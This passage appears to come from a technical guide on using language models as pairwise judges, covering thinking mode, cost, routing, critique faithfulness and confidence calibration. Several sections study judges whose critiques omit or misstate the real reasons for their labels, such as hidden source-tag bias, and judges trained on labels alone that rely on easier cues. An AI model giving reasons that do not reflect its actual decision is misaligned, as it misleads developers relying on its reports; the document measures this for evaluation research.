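Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested thinking mode with Qwen3, a family of open models that can run with it on or off. They used three small versions, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and showed them every RewardBench pair in both orders. They also tried other ways to improve the judge with thinking off, such as adding a rubric to the prompt. These are the results for the 4B model:

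| RewardBench category | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking off, with rubric | Compute with thinking, relative to off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 1.47 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% | 1.87 |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% | 1.50 |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% | 2.45 |

The largest gains were on Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, and on Chat Hard, where most pairs come from LLMBar and the judge has to check each response against the instruction. On ordinary chat, the judge was already correct about 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

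Thinking also turned some correct labels into wrong ones. On Chat Hard, it corrected 22.5% of the labels and made 4.0% wrong, or almost six corrected for each one made wrong. On ordinary chat, it corrected 2.7% and made 1.8% wrong, so the extra compute improved accuracy very little. On Reasoning, it corrected 16.6% and made 1.7% wrong. That is a net gain of about 15 points, but the accuracy figures in the same paper show a gain of 19, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

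With thinking off, the 4B judge probably still wrote a short explanation as well as a label, since it used 18% to 30% as much compute for writing its output as for reading the prompt, far more than a single letter needs. If so, the gains from thinking measure the benefit of a long reasoning trace over a short explanation. The gains over a judge that outputs only a label could be larger or smaller.

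Thinking raised the accuracy of the smallest judge, the 0.6B model, from 51.5% to 70.3% on Reasoning, but only from 44.5% to 46.6% on Chat Hard, still below chance. The 0.6B judge also failed to give a verdict in the right format on 13.9% of Reasoning pairs with thinking on, compared with 7.5% with it off. The 4B judge almost never made this error in either mode.

The gains for the 4B judge held in other languages. Jayarao and colleagues ran it on a sample from 23 language versions of M-RewardBench, a translation of the test set. Average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.5%, while accuracy on ordinary chat again barely changed.

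Thinking also made the 4B judge less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Across 1,000 sampled examples, average swap consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3%. When another model made the wrong response longer, the judge kept its verdict 83.5% of the time with thinking on and 73.9% with it off. But thinking slightly lowered consistency on Chat Hard, from 85.7% to 83.7%, when the prompt attributed a response to ChatGPT or a human expert.

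### Why the rubric did better on safety

On Safety, judging with a rubric and thinking off scored 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for thinking without a rubric. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments depend on a policy, and a judge can't work out a developer's policy by thinking harder. If the policy requires refusals to be short and not to repeat the harmful request, the judge needs to be given that rule.

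But the rubrics also gave the judge part of the answer. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and the one for dangerous requests lists refusal as the correct behaviour. Another covers unsafe prompts "where refusal is required", and a third covers safe prompts that models often refuse by mistake. In practice, a judge first has to work out whether a request is dangerous, which is often the hard part, but these rubrics already included that information.

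A developer who uses one rubric for all requests would therefore probably see an advantage smaller than 7.6 points. Giving a judge the safety policy is still sensible because the policy takes up few tokens, and the rubric prompt used only 1.26 times the compute of the plain one. A developer could also combine a rubric with thinking mode, but the study's results don't cover that.

The study's other alternatives did less well overall. Showing the 4B judge seven labelled examples raised its average accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 10.5 for thinking. It also used about eight times the compute of the plain prompt, though that figure may be too high, because a provider can store the processed examples and reuse them if every prompt starts with the same ones. A reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised accuracy on Reasoning to 85.7%, but the compute figure for that method doesn't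 include writing the reference.

### When checking helps and when it distracts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern when they tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The gains from thinking were largest in mathematics and coding. They were small in safety and general knowledge, and in some cases thinking made the judge worse. The possible gain also shrank as the models got larger, because the larger judges were already more accurate with thinking off.

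Their case studies suggest that thinking helps when the judge has to verify something. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, and one response says 408 while the other says 418. Both look plausible, so a judge that has to answer immediately may pick the one that is better presented. A judge that first writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408 only has to see which response matches. Thinking also helps when the judge has to trace code line by line or count the sentences in an answer that should have only one.

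If one response is obviously better, the judge usually picks it with or without thinking first, and the trace only adds tokens. Thinking also helps little on a factual question if the judge lacks the relevant fact. The judge can reason at length about which of two dates is more likely, but this won't supply the missing fact.

In other cases, thinking makes the judge consider things that shouldn't affect the decision. With the bread question, a judge might first note that the first reply is correct and follows the limit, then raise whether an ordinary reader knows the word "recrystallise", whether the user would have liked storage advice, and whether the second reply is warmer. Each point is reasonable on its own, but together they can outweigh the instruction to answer in one sentence. A longer trace gives the judge more chances to raise such points.

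The judge may also use different criteria for different pairs, which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call situational preference in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had 13 models compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. They measured how often swapping the order changed the verdict, and how many verdicts would have to change before the six answers formed a consistent ranking. When all six answers came from the same model, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases.

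Making the judges reason more deeply improved consistency only slightly. Having them write their own rubric helped more, reducing order-related inconsistency by 16.1% and violations of a consistent ranking by 11.0%. These appear to be relative reductions, in which case a judge that was inconsistent on 25% of pairs would still be inconsistent on about 21%. A rubric may help because the judge chooses its criteria before it compares the two answers.

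Feng and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy. Across the 13 models, the more consistent judges also tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.8 with LLMBar and 0.9 with RewardBench 2. But making a given judge more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

The small effect of deeper reasoning seems to conflict with the jump in swap consistency that Jayarao and colleagues found. This may be partly because they compared a 4B model with and without thinking, whereas Feng and colleagues varied how deeply a model reasoned. The first few hundred tokens of reasoning may matter much more than the next few thousand.

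### The cost in tokens, money and time

Suppose a developer wants labels for 10,000 pairs, with each pair judged in both orders, for a total of 20,000 calls. Each call has 1,000 input tokens for the instructions, the user's prompt and the two responses. A label alone takes 5 output tokens, and a critique with a label takes 400. Providers usually charge more for output than for input, so this example uses prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

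| Plan | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-only on every pair | 20,000 | 20 million | 0.1 million | $20.50 |
| Critique on every pair | 20,000 | 20 million | 8 million | $60.00 |
| Label-only, then critiques on 2,000 disputed pairs | 24,000 | 24 million | 1.7 million | $32.50 |

Writing a critique first multiplies the judge's output by 80 but the cost by only about three, because the judge has to read the responses either way. The increase in cost depends heavily on input length. Critiques would raise the cost from $80.50 to $120 (about 50%) with 4,000 input tokens per call, and from $6.50 to $46 (about sevenfold) with 300.

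In the third plan, the developer first runs the label-only judge in both orders and asks for critiques only where the two verdicts disagree. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the second round needs 4,000 calls and costs $12. The plan is cheaper than asking for critiques on every pair as long as the verdicts disagree on fewer than about 66% of pairs.

Thinking mode usually costs more than a critique because the traces are longer. With 2,000 output tokens per call, the same 10,000 pairs would cost $220. Published compute ratios can understate the added cost if they include reading the prompt. Jayarao and colleagues report such a ratio for the 4B judge, which used 1.47 to 2.45 times as much compute with thinking on. The compute for the output alone rose by a factor of about 3.6 to 7.3. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens and found ratios between 3.4 and 11.2 for a model of the same size, depending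 on the dataset. For a developer who pays several times more for output than for input, the output ratio gives a better estimate of the bill.

Even so, the cost per corrected label can be low. In the example, critiques on every pair cost an extra $39.50. If they raised accuracy by two points, they would correct a net 200 labels at about 20 cents each. For comparison, Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $48,500 for 3,069 judgments, or about $16 per judgment. If critiques don't improve accuracy, the $39.50 pays only for written explanations of the labels.

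The extra time a critique takes can matter more than its extra cost. A model reads its input quickly because it can process many tokens at once, but it writes its output one token at a time. Suppose the judge writes 100 tokens per second and each call takes half a second to start. A label then takes about 0.55 seconds and a critique 4.5 seconds. With 50 calls running at a time, the 20,000 calls take about 4 minutes for labels and 30 minutes for critiques.

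Few developers would mind waiting half an hour for a leaderboard. But if an application has the judge pick between two answers before the user sees anything, an extra four seconds is very noticeable. The delay also adds up in reinforcement learning, where each update may have to wait for the judge's labels.

### Critiques only where they are needed

If critiques are requested only for disputed pairs, a pair on which the label-only judge makes the same mistake in both orders never reaches the second round. The budget table doesn't show this weakness.

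The results for the 4B Qwen3 judge show roughly how often this happens. With thinking off, it had 60.1% accuracy and 72.8% swap consistency on Chat Hard. It was therefore right in exactly one order on 27.2% of pairs. Those pairs contribute 13.6 points to its accuracy, so the other 46.5 points come from pairs it judged correctly in both orders. It was wrong in both orders on the remaining 26.3% of pairs.

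Even if the second round got every disputed pair right, accuracy would be 46.5% + 27.2% = 73.7%, below the 78.8% from using thinking on every pair. On Reasoning, the same calculation gives at most about 89%, compared with 96.1% for thinking on every pair. These are estimates because the consistency figures come from a sample of the data, but the difference is large. Disagreement between the two orders is useful for finding the judge's errors on ordinary chat, but works poorly on pairs designed to mislead, because the judge often picks the same wrong response in both orders.

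A developer can instead decide in advance which pairs need thinking. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program called a router to do this. The router receives an embedding of the prompt and the two responses, which is a list of numbers that represents their content, and decides whether the judge should run with thinking on or off. Its aim is to get as many labels right as possible within a budget:

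maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ C

Here r is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't, c is the number of tokens a judgment uses relative to one without thinking, and C is the budget for the average c. If C is 3, the average judgment may use up to three times as many tokens as one without thinking.

A router trained on one kind of data may fail on another. For example, it may learn from short safety questions, where thinking is fairly cheap, and then overspend when it meets long mathematics problems. To guard against this, their method, RACER, gives more weight in training to the examples that go badly:

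weight for accuracy ∝ exp((r̄ − r) / τ)

weight for cost ∝ exp((c − c̄) / τ)

Here r̄ and c̄ are the batch averages, and τ controls how strong the weighting is. A pair where the chosen mode gave a wrong label counts about 2.7 times as much as one where it gave a right label when τ = 1, and about 7.4 times as much when τ = 0.5. The second weight makes pairs with higher c count more towards the budget, so the router learns to stay somewhat under it.

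In one test, the router was trained on safety data, where thinking used 3.4 times as many tokens as not thinking, and then applied to a different set, where it used 4.7 times as many. The version with the cost weight stayed within the budget every time, but it got fewer labels right than versions without the weight because it used thinking less often.

On data similar to its training data, RACER was at least as accurate as always thinking, at roughly half the cost. A router can be more accurate than constant thinking because thinking makes some correct labels wrong, and the router can skip thinking on some of those pairs. On Chat Hard in the study by Jayarao and colleagues, at least one of the two modes, thinking or non-thinking, was right on 82.8% of pairs, so a perfect router would have scored four percentage points higher than thinking alone.

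RACER was also more accurate than three earlier routers on the three standard test sets, with a budget of 4. With the 4B judge, it scored 85.8%, and the earlier router that used the least of the budget scored 84.1%. But RACER used 3.4 times as much of the budget as a judgment without thinking, and that router used only 2.5 times as much, so part of RACER's advantage may come from using more. In a separate test with the 4B judge, raising the budget from 2 to 3 improved accuracy from 85.5% to 86.7%, but raising it to 4 didn't improve it further.

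Training RACER for the standard test sets took about 40,000 pairs with known labels, each judged both with and without thinking. Many developers don't have that much data, but they can make a simpler version that chooses the mode by task. They could use thinking for mathematics, code and prompts with many explicit requirements, a written policy for safety, and label-only judging for ordinary chat.

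A few hundred gold labels for each task are enough to check whether a rule like this is worthwhile. The developer runs both formats on the same pairs and counts how many labels the longer format corrects and how many it gets newly wrong. If it corrects 20 labels in 200 pairs and gets 8 newly wrong, accuracy rises by six points. If the formats were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.6% of the time. If it corrects 9 and gets 8 newly wrong, there is no reason to generate the longer output on that task.

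## Checking whether the critique supports the label

A judge that guesses between two responses will be right about half the time, so a correct label is weak evidence that the critique before it was good. A developer who wants to show critiques to users, or train a model on them, needs to know whether the critique's claims are true, whether they imply the label, and whether they caused the judge to choose it.

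### Three bad critiques

These invented critiques compare the two replies to the bread question, of which the first is the better one.

| Critique and label | Fault |
| --- | --- |
| "The first reply explains the role of starch and tells the user how to store the bread. A." | The first reply contains no storage advice. |
| "The second reply gives the wrong cause and breaks the one-sentence limit, but it is friendly and practical. B." | The claims are fair, but they favour A. |
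| "The first reply gives the right cause in one sentence. The second does neither. A." | The judge would have picked the first slot whatever it contained. |

In the second critique, the judge lists the decisive error and then prefers the reply that contains it. Jeong and colleagues found this pattern in most of the wrong choices they read. Whether the claims imply the label depends on the judge's instructions, since a developer who valued warmth above accuracy might accept B.

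The fault in the third critique shows up only when the developer swaps the replies, not from reading the critique. After the swap, the judge picks the reply about dry air, this time praising its practical tips.

Whether the critique caused the label is also a separate question from whether its reasons explain the label. The critique can cause the label only if the judge writes it first. Even then, a preference for the first slot may have led the judge to praise the first reply, and that praise may have led to the label. The critique would then have caused the label, but the reasons in it wouldn't be why the first reply won. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the features of the texts that determined the decision. By this definition, a false critique can still be faithful. For example, a judge might pick the second reply because the judge mistakenly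 treats dry air as the right cause, and say so in the critique.

### Comparing the critique with human reasons

One way to grade a critique is to compare it with the reasons people gave for their choice. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, led by Alibaba's Qwen team) did this for 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts explained their preferences. GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate points and dropped vague ones, leaving three to seven points per pair.

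Each judge lists its five most important reasons before giving its label. A second model then scores how fully each reason covers each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a broad remark can't count for several. The judge's rationale consistency is the highest total score any such matching gives, divided by the number of human points and averaged over all response pairs.

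In one example, a user wants ads for a product called Tips, with a "count limit 100". The experts preferred response B and made four points: A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and runs over 100 characters, while B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked B. o3 covered three of the four points and scored 75%. o3-mini scored 0% because it covered none of them and instead praised B's emoji and a heading that claimed the ads were under 100 characters.

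Across the whole set, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its consistency was also much lower. The highest rationale consistency among the 19 models was only about 0.4.

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean only that a judge gives right labels for wrong reasons. In AI safety, the phrase usually describes a model that has goals of its own and behaves well in training to avoid correction. The results are not evidence that o3-mini intended to deceive anyone.

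### Training on labels alone

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3 judges with reinforcement learning under two different rewards. One reward was 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The other multiplied that number by a score for the reasons:

reason score = (sum of P@k over the matching reasons) / (number of human points)

Here k is a matching reason's place in the judge's list, and P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match a human point. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 ≈ 0.16, so the score is higher when the judge puts the important reasons first. If the label is wrong, the score is zero regardless of the reasons.

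| Measure | Before training | Trained on labels | Trained on labels and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B | not given | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B | not given | 75.7% | 82.0% |

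Training on labels alone made the judge's reasons worse, although both versions of the judge earned almost the same reward for their labels during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge stops checking carefully because doing so adds little to a reward that only counts correct labels, and that it relies instead on cues that are easier to use.

The rise to 0.37 is less impressive than it looks, because the combined reward trained the judge on nearly the same measure. On creative writing, where different people wrote the reasons, consistency barely rose above its starting point. The accuracy results are better evidence, because RM-Bench tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors and ignore style, and JudgeBench has verifiable answers. The JudgeBench gain is about 22 of 350 pairs, and the smaller Qwen3-14B gained nine points there.

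The combined reward also produced a more useful judge for training chat models. A model trained with this judge scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the label-only judge.

Wang and colleagues tried rewarding the reasons alone as well, but the judge then gave labels that contradicted its own reasons.

### The objection to human reasons

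A critique can match the human reasons and still be wrong. The user who asked for ads with a "count limit 100" may have meant words, in which case response A did not break the limit and both the experts and o3 were wrong about it. The measure also ignores extra claims, so a judge that covers all four human points and invents a fifth still gets full marks. A valid reason that the experts missed adds nothing to the score.

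Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Judging the Justification* that a critique can be valid even if it differs from the human reasons, and that one resembling those reasons can still rest on unsupported claims.

Wang and colleagues partly address this concern. Replacing the model that matches the reasons hardly changed the scores, and judges ranked similarly on the creative writing set (a rank correlation of 0.85). This suggests that the measure is stable, but it could still reward wrong reasons. The gain on JudgeBench is stronger evidence because its gold labels don't depend on taste.

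They give no comparable reply on faithfulness. They write that under their method the label must follow from the reasons, but the reward scores the reasons and the label separately, and none of their experiments changes a reason to see whether the label changes too.

### Checking a critique without human reasons

DECERT, the method from Sun and colleagues, gives a critique three scores without using human reasons. For soundness, a model checks the claims against the responses, and a conclusion can score no higher than its weakest premise. For coverage, a model that hasn't seen the critique lists up to six issues that should affect the choice, and another step checks how many of them the critique addresses. The third score, decision support, measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the label:

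support = (1 + f − o − u) / 2

Each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest case, f is the total weight of the criteria on which the critique favours the chosen response, o is the total weight of those on which it favours the other response, and u is the total weight of those it leaves unresolved. Unresolved criteria count against the label because they might favour the other response.

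For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. The second critique in the bread example favours the first reply on correctness and instructions. If "practical" counts as a win for the second reply on completeness, and clarity is unresolved, the support for label B is (1 + 0.25 − 0.60 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.25. The support for label A would be 0.60.

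Sun and colleagues tested the scores by damaging 2,000 critiques in different ways and counting how often each score fell by more than 0.05. The combined score is the geometric mean of the individual scores, so one very low score pulls it down sharply.

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
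| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Label reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Missing issues were the hardest to catch. The combined score also fell for 20.5% of critiques when the only change was to add true but irrelevant details.

DECERT uses these scores to choose training examples, including pairs of critiques that reach the same correct label. In one such pair, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gives 6.62 hours, which is right, and response B gives about five minutes. Both critiques pick A, but one describes B's answer as "factually correct" and prefers A mostly for its presentation. Training on labels alone would treat the two critiques as equally good, but DECERT gives the flawed one a soundness score of 0.232 and the other 0.944.

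Compared with training on labels alone, DECERT raised RM-Bench accuracy from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen3-8B. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 3.5 and 3.7 points. Those gains amount to only about a dozen pairs per model, so on their own they could be due to chance.

A critique can get full coverage and still miss most of the issues people would mention, because coverage is measured against a list written by GPT-4o-mini. On 500 examples with human annotations, that model found only 29% of the issues people had identified. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests don't establish faithfulness.

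### Learning key points from a few human critiques

Human critiques are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges on 60,000 pairs of which only 12,000 had one. During training, a helper model called MetaCritic writes a list of key points for each pair, then marks each point in the judge's critique as a match, missing or incorrect. With m matches, u missing points and e incorrect ones, the critique scores

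2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with two matches, one missing point and one incorrect point scores 4/7, or 0.57. The judge gets credit for this score only if its label is right. Li and colleagues added this condition so that the judge would not be rewarded for good-looking critiques with wrong labels.

If the judge gets the label wrong on every attempt at a pair, it revises one critique using MetaCritic's list and marks, without seeing the gold label. After training, the judge works without MetaCritic.

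Qwen3-4B averaged 69.2% accuracy across seven test sets, compared with 65.9% when trained on labels alone. Gemma3-12B averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.4% when trained on labels alone. Removing the critique score from Gemma's training raised the share of correct labels with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.5 assessed the critiques, and a critique counted as unreliable if its core argument matched the human one by half or less. This measure is therefore open to the same objection as rationale consistency.

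For the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, MetaCritic learns to write key points that score critiques with correct labels higher than critiques with wrong ones. This can teach it to reward a bad critique that happened to reach the correct label, which is the problem the method is meant to solve. Training MetaCritic on human critiques first, and continuing to include them in later training, should reduce this problem.

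### Having the judge compare its own critiques

*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to choose between two of its own critiques as well as between two responses. To judge a pair of responses, the model writes eight critiques, each with a label. It takes the critique it generated with the highest confidence, compares the other seven with it, and uses the majority label among those it prefers.

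ReflectRM raised average accuracy on four test sets from 72.7% to 76.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 75.1% to 77.3% for Qwen3-8B. The 4B judge got 64.5% of pairs right in both orders across five test sets, up 10.2 points.

Much of the accuracy gain came from parts of the method other than comparing critiques. When Qin and colleagues chose the same number of critiques at random instead of having the 4B judge compare them, average accuracy on two of the test sets fell only from 81.9% to 80.9%. With the comparisons, the method also takes roughly twice as much computation as a simple vote over eight critiques.

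Each training example for these comparisons pairs a critique that reached the right label with one that reached the wrong label. Qin and colleagues argue that judging only which critique is more reasonable reduces the risk of rewarding after-the-fact justifications. But a critique that makes false claims and reaches the right label by chance still counts as the better one. ReflectRM is good evidence that comparing critiques can improve labels, but it provides little evidence about whether the critiques are true or faithful.

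### An audit of a judge's critiques

A developer can audit a judge without training anything, starting with perhaps 100 critiques that include both right and wrong labels. If a label is wrong but the critique's claims are mostly true, the judge is probably weighing the evidence badly, and clearer criteria may help. If the label is wrong and the claims are false, the judge needs to check the responses better.

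The first step is to split each critique into claims that a reader can check one at a time. For example, "The second reply blames dry air and uses three sentences" becomes two claims. Some claims, such as "The first reply is clearer", may not be checkable, and their share is worth recording. Splitting doesn't show whether a claim is true, and a careless split can drop a qualification that made the claim accurate.

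Next, someone checks a random sample of the claims against the responses, running code or looking up facts where necessary. If 8 of 100 claims are false, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a standard error of about 2.7 points if the claims are independent. Claims from the same critique often aren't independent, so it is better to sample from many critiques.

This step checks whether the critique's claims are true, but it can't reveal what the critique left out. A reader can catch omissions by listing the important differences between the responses before seeing the critique. An omission doesn't prove that the model lacked the information, since Mukherjee and Sitaram found signals in judges' activations that the judges' verdicts didn't reflect.

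A critique's claims can also be true but trivial. A useful yes-or-no question from *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) is whether the critique identifies a specific, substantive reason why the chosen answer is better. Generic praise and remarks about formatting don't count. The paper applies this question only to correct labels, and the evaluator knows which answer is correct, so a yes doesn't show that the critique alone would lead anyone to the label.

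To test whether the critique supports the label, the developer removes the label and any sentence that announces the winner, then gives a second reader the critique and the judge's instructions. The reader shouldn't see the responses, because they could pick the better one without using the critique. If the reader infers the judge's label 95 times out of 100, the critiques usually point to the labels. However, the reader could get the same result if every critique simply praised the winner, or if the critiques' claims were all false. When the reader infers the other label, the developer should check whether the critique contradicts the judge's label or the instructions leave it unclear how to weigh the critique's points.

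The last step is to alter the critique and have the judge produce a new label from the altered text. In the bread example, the developer could change "dry air, which is the wrong cause" to "dry air, which is the right cause". They should also reword the sentence without changing its meaning, because any edit may change the label. If reversing the claim changes 60 of 100 labels and rewording it changes 5, many of the labels depend on the critique's claims.

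An unchanged label is harder to interpret. The judge can still see the responses, so it may have rejected the false claim, as a careful judge should. Deleting a claim instead of making it false avoids this problem, but the judge may find the same fact again in the responses. If token probabilities are available, they can show an effect too small to change the label. In thinking mode, the decision may already be in the reasoning trace, so editing only the visible critique is a weak test. Some providers don't let developers insert an altered critique into the judge's own output. Pasting it into the prompt instead tests how the judge responds to someone else's critique.

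Even if the label changes every time, the critique may not give the real reasons for the choice. The order of the responses may have influenced what the judge wrote in the critique. To test this, the developer has to change the input and let the judge write a new critique. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) swaps source tags on the responses, such as "human" and "LLM", and measures how often the label changes and how often the critique mentions the tags. If the label changes often but the critiques rarely mention the tags, this suggests that the critiques leave out a real influence.

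In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o picked the first response 18 percentage points more often when its source was labeled "expert" and the other's "unknown" than when the source labels were reversed. If the critiques discuss only accuracy and clarity, they omit part of the reason for those choices.

The developer can also change the content of a response so that the other one should win. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied judges that grade single answers against a rubric. It reversed the relevant evidence in 493 medical conversations, and the verdict reversed in only 37.7% of them. Some of the edits or rubrics may have been faulty, but a judge that often misses such changes is probably relying on something other than the evidence. For a pairwise judge, the same test shows whether the critique and the label both change when the evidence changes. It can't rule out influences that the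 developer didn't vary.

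## Getting a confidence that can be trusted

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and gets 2,000 wrong. If it also gives a confidence for each label, and the wrong labels tend to have low confidence, the developer can keep the high-confidence labels and have people judge the rest.

Confidence here means the probability that the label is right, which is easy to confuse with the strength of the judge's preference. If two essays are identical except for one spelling mistake, a judge can be almost certain that the correctly spelled one is better while preferring it only slightly.

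The right confidence depends on where the gold labels come from, so it can differ from the share of people who would choose the same response. Suppose 60% of people would choose the first of two letters of condolence, and the judge estimates this share correctly. If the gold label is one person's choice, the judge should give "first" a confidence of 60%. If the gold label is the majority choice of three people, the confidence should be about 65%, and with 101 people it should be about 98%.

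A result from October 2026 suggests that a judge's confidence can help predict people's choices. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), gpt-6-luna read a description of a student and picked which of two tutoring answers the student would prefer. It made 16 choices per pair, spread evenly over both orders and both ways of assigning the letters A and B, and the split between those choices gave its confidence. Two of the researchers did the same task on 204 pairs, and the judge's confidence predicted how often they chose the answer it favoured. This doesn't directly show that the two people agreed with each other more often when the judge was confident. Overall, they agreed with each other on 69.6% of pairs, and with the judge on 73% and 74%.

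### Where a confidence comes from

Token probabilities are the source of confidence that takes the least compute, because they need no extra calls, but some providers don't return them. Just before writing its label, the judge assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "A" gets 0.72 and "B" gets 0.18, the developer divides each by their total of 0.90, so the confidence in A is 0.80.

The developer can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model, but the wording of the question matters. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asked its judges for a score between 0 ("total guess") and 1 ("absolute certainty"). A judge that followed this scale exactly would give a score of 0 to a guess between two responses, even though the guess is right half the time. Asking for the probability that response A is better than response B avoids this mismatch.

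Another option is to run the judge several times and use the share of runs that gave the majority label as its confidence. This measures how stable the label is, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1. Simulated annotators, a method from *Trust or Escalate* (2025), also varies the prompt. In the version that Badshah and colleagues tested, the judge labels the pair five times, each time after seeing a different set of five labelled examples, as if five people with different tastes were judging. The confidence can then only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

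The swap test also gives a confidence, since a label that stays the same when the responses are swapped is more likely to be right. This confidence has only two levels, but averaging the token probabilities over the two orders gives a finer measure from the same two calls.

### Calibration and separation

A confidence is well calibrated if labels given at 80% are right 80% of the time. The most common measure of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The developer sorts the labels into ranges of confidence, called bins, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

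ECE = sum over bins of (labels in the bin / all labels) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here are invented results for 100 labels, 70 of which are right:

| Confidence | Labels | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (c − o)², where c is the confidence in a label and o is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right label at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The 50 labels in the top row therefore add 42 × 0.0025 + 8 × 0.9025 ≈ 7.3. The middle row adds about 7.9 and the bottom row about 5.1, so the Brier score is 20.25 / 100 ≈ 0.20. Lower is better for both measures.

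Confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for separating right labels from wrong ones. Suppose a second judge is also right on 70% of pairs and gives every label a confidence of 0.70. Its ECE is zero, but a developer can't use its confidence to decide which labels to check.

The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means that every right label ranks above every wrong one. The table compares the two judges and a corrected version of the first, where the developer replaced each confidence with the accuracy in that row (for example, 0.95 becomes 0.84).

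| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First judge | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| First judge, corrected | 0 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Second judge, always 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The correction fixed the calibration without changing the AUROC, because it kept the labels in the same order. Separation matters more than calibration when choosing a source of confidence, because no relabelling of the scale can repair poor separation, whereas a developer with a few hundred gold labels can usually correct the calibration this way.

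Badshah and colleagues measured both for several sources. These are their results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, on a sample of MT-Bench votes without ties:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability, one order | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Stated number | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Agreement between the two orders | 0.204 | 0.679 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.182 | 0.600 |
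| Token probability, averaged over both orders | 0.174 | 0.777 |

The stated number had the best calibration, so a developer who looked only at ECE would have picked it, even though it was the only source no better than chance at finding mistakes. The other three judges' stated numbers were no better at finding mistakes, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.50 on three test sets, although the odd scale in the prompt may have contributed to this. Their calibration varied, with the lowest ECE of any source tested on all three sets for Llama-3.1-70B but on none for Qwen2.5-32B.

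### What a critique does to the token probability

After the judge writes a critique, the token probability of its label is usually close to 0 or 1, even if it could almost as easily have written a critique that favoured the other response.

The probability that the developer wants is an average over all the critiques that the judge might have written:

P(A) = sum over critiques c of P(c) × P(A | c)

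Suppose a judge writes a critique favouring A 60% of the time and one favouring B 40% of the time, and then gives the favoured response a probability of 0.99. Averaged over critiques, P(A) is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60. But a single run shows a confidence of 0.99 in whichever response its critique favours.

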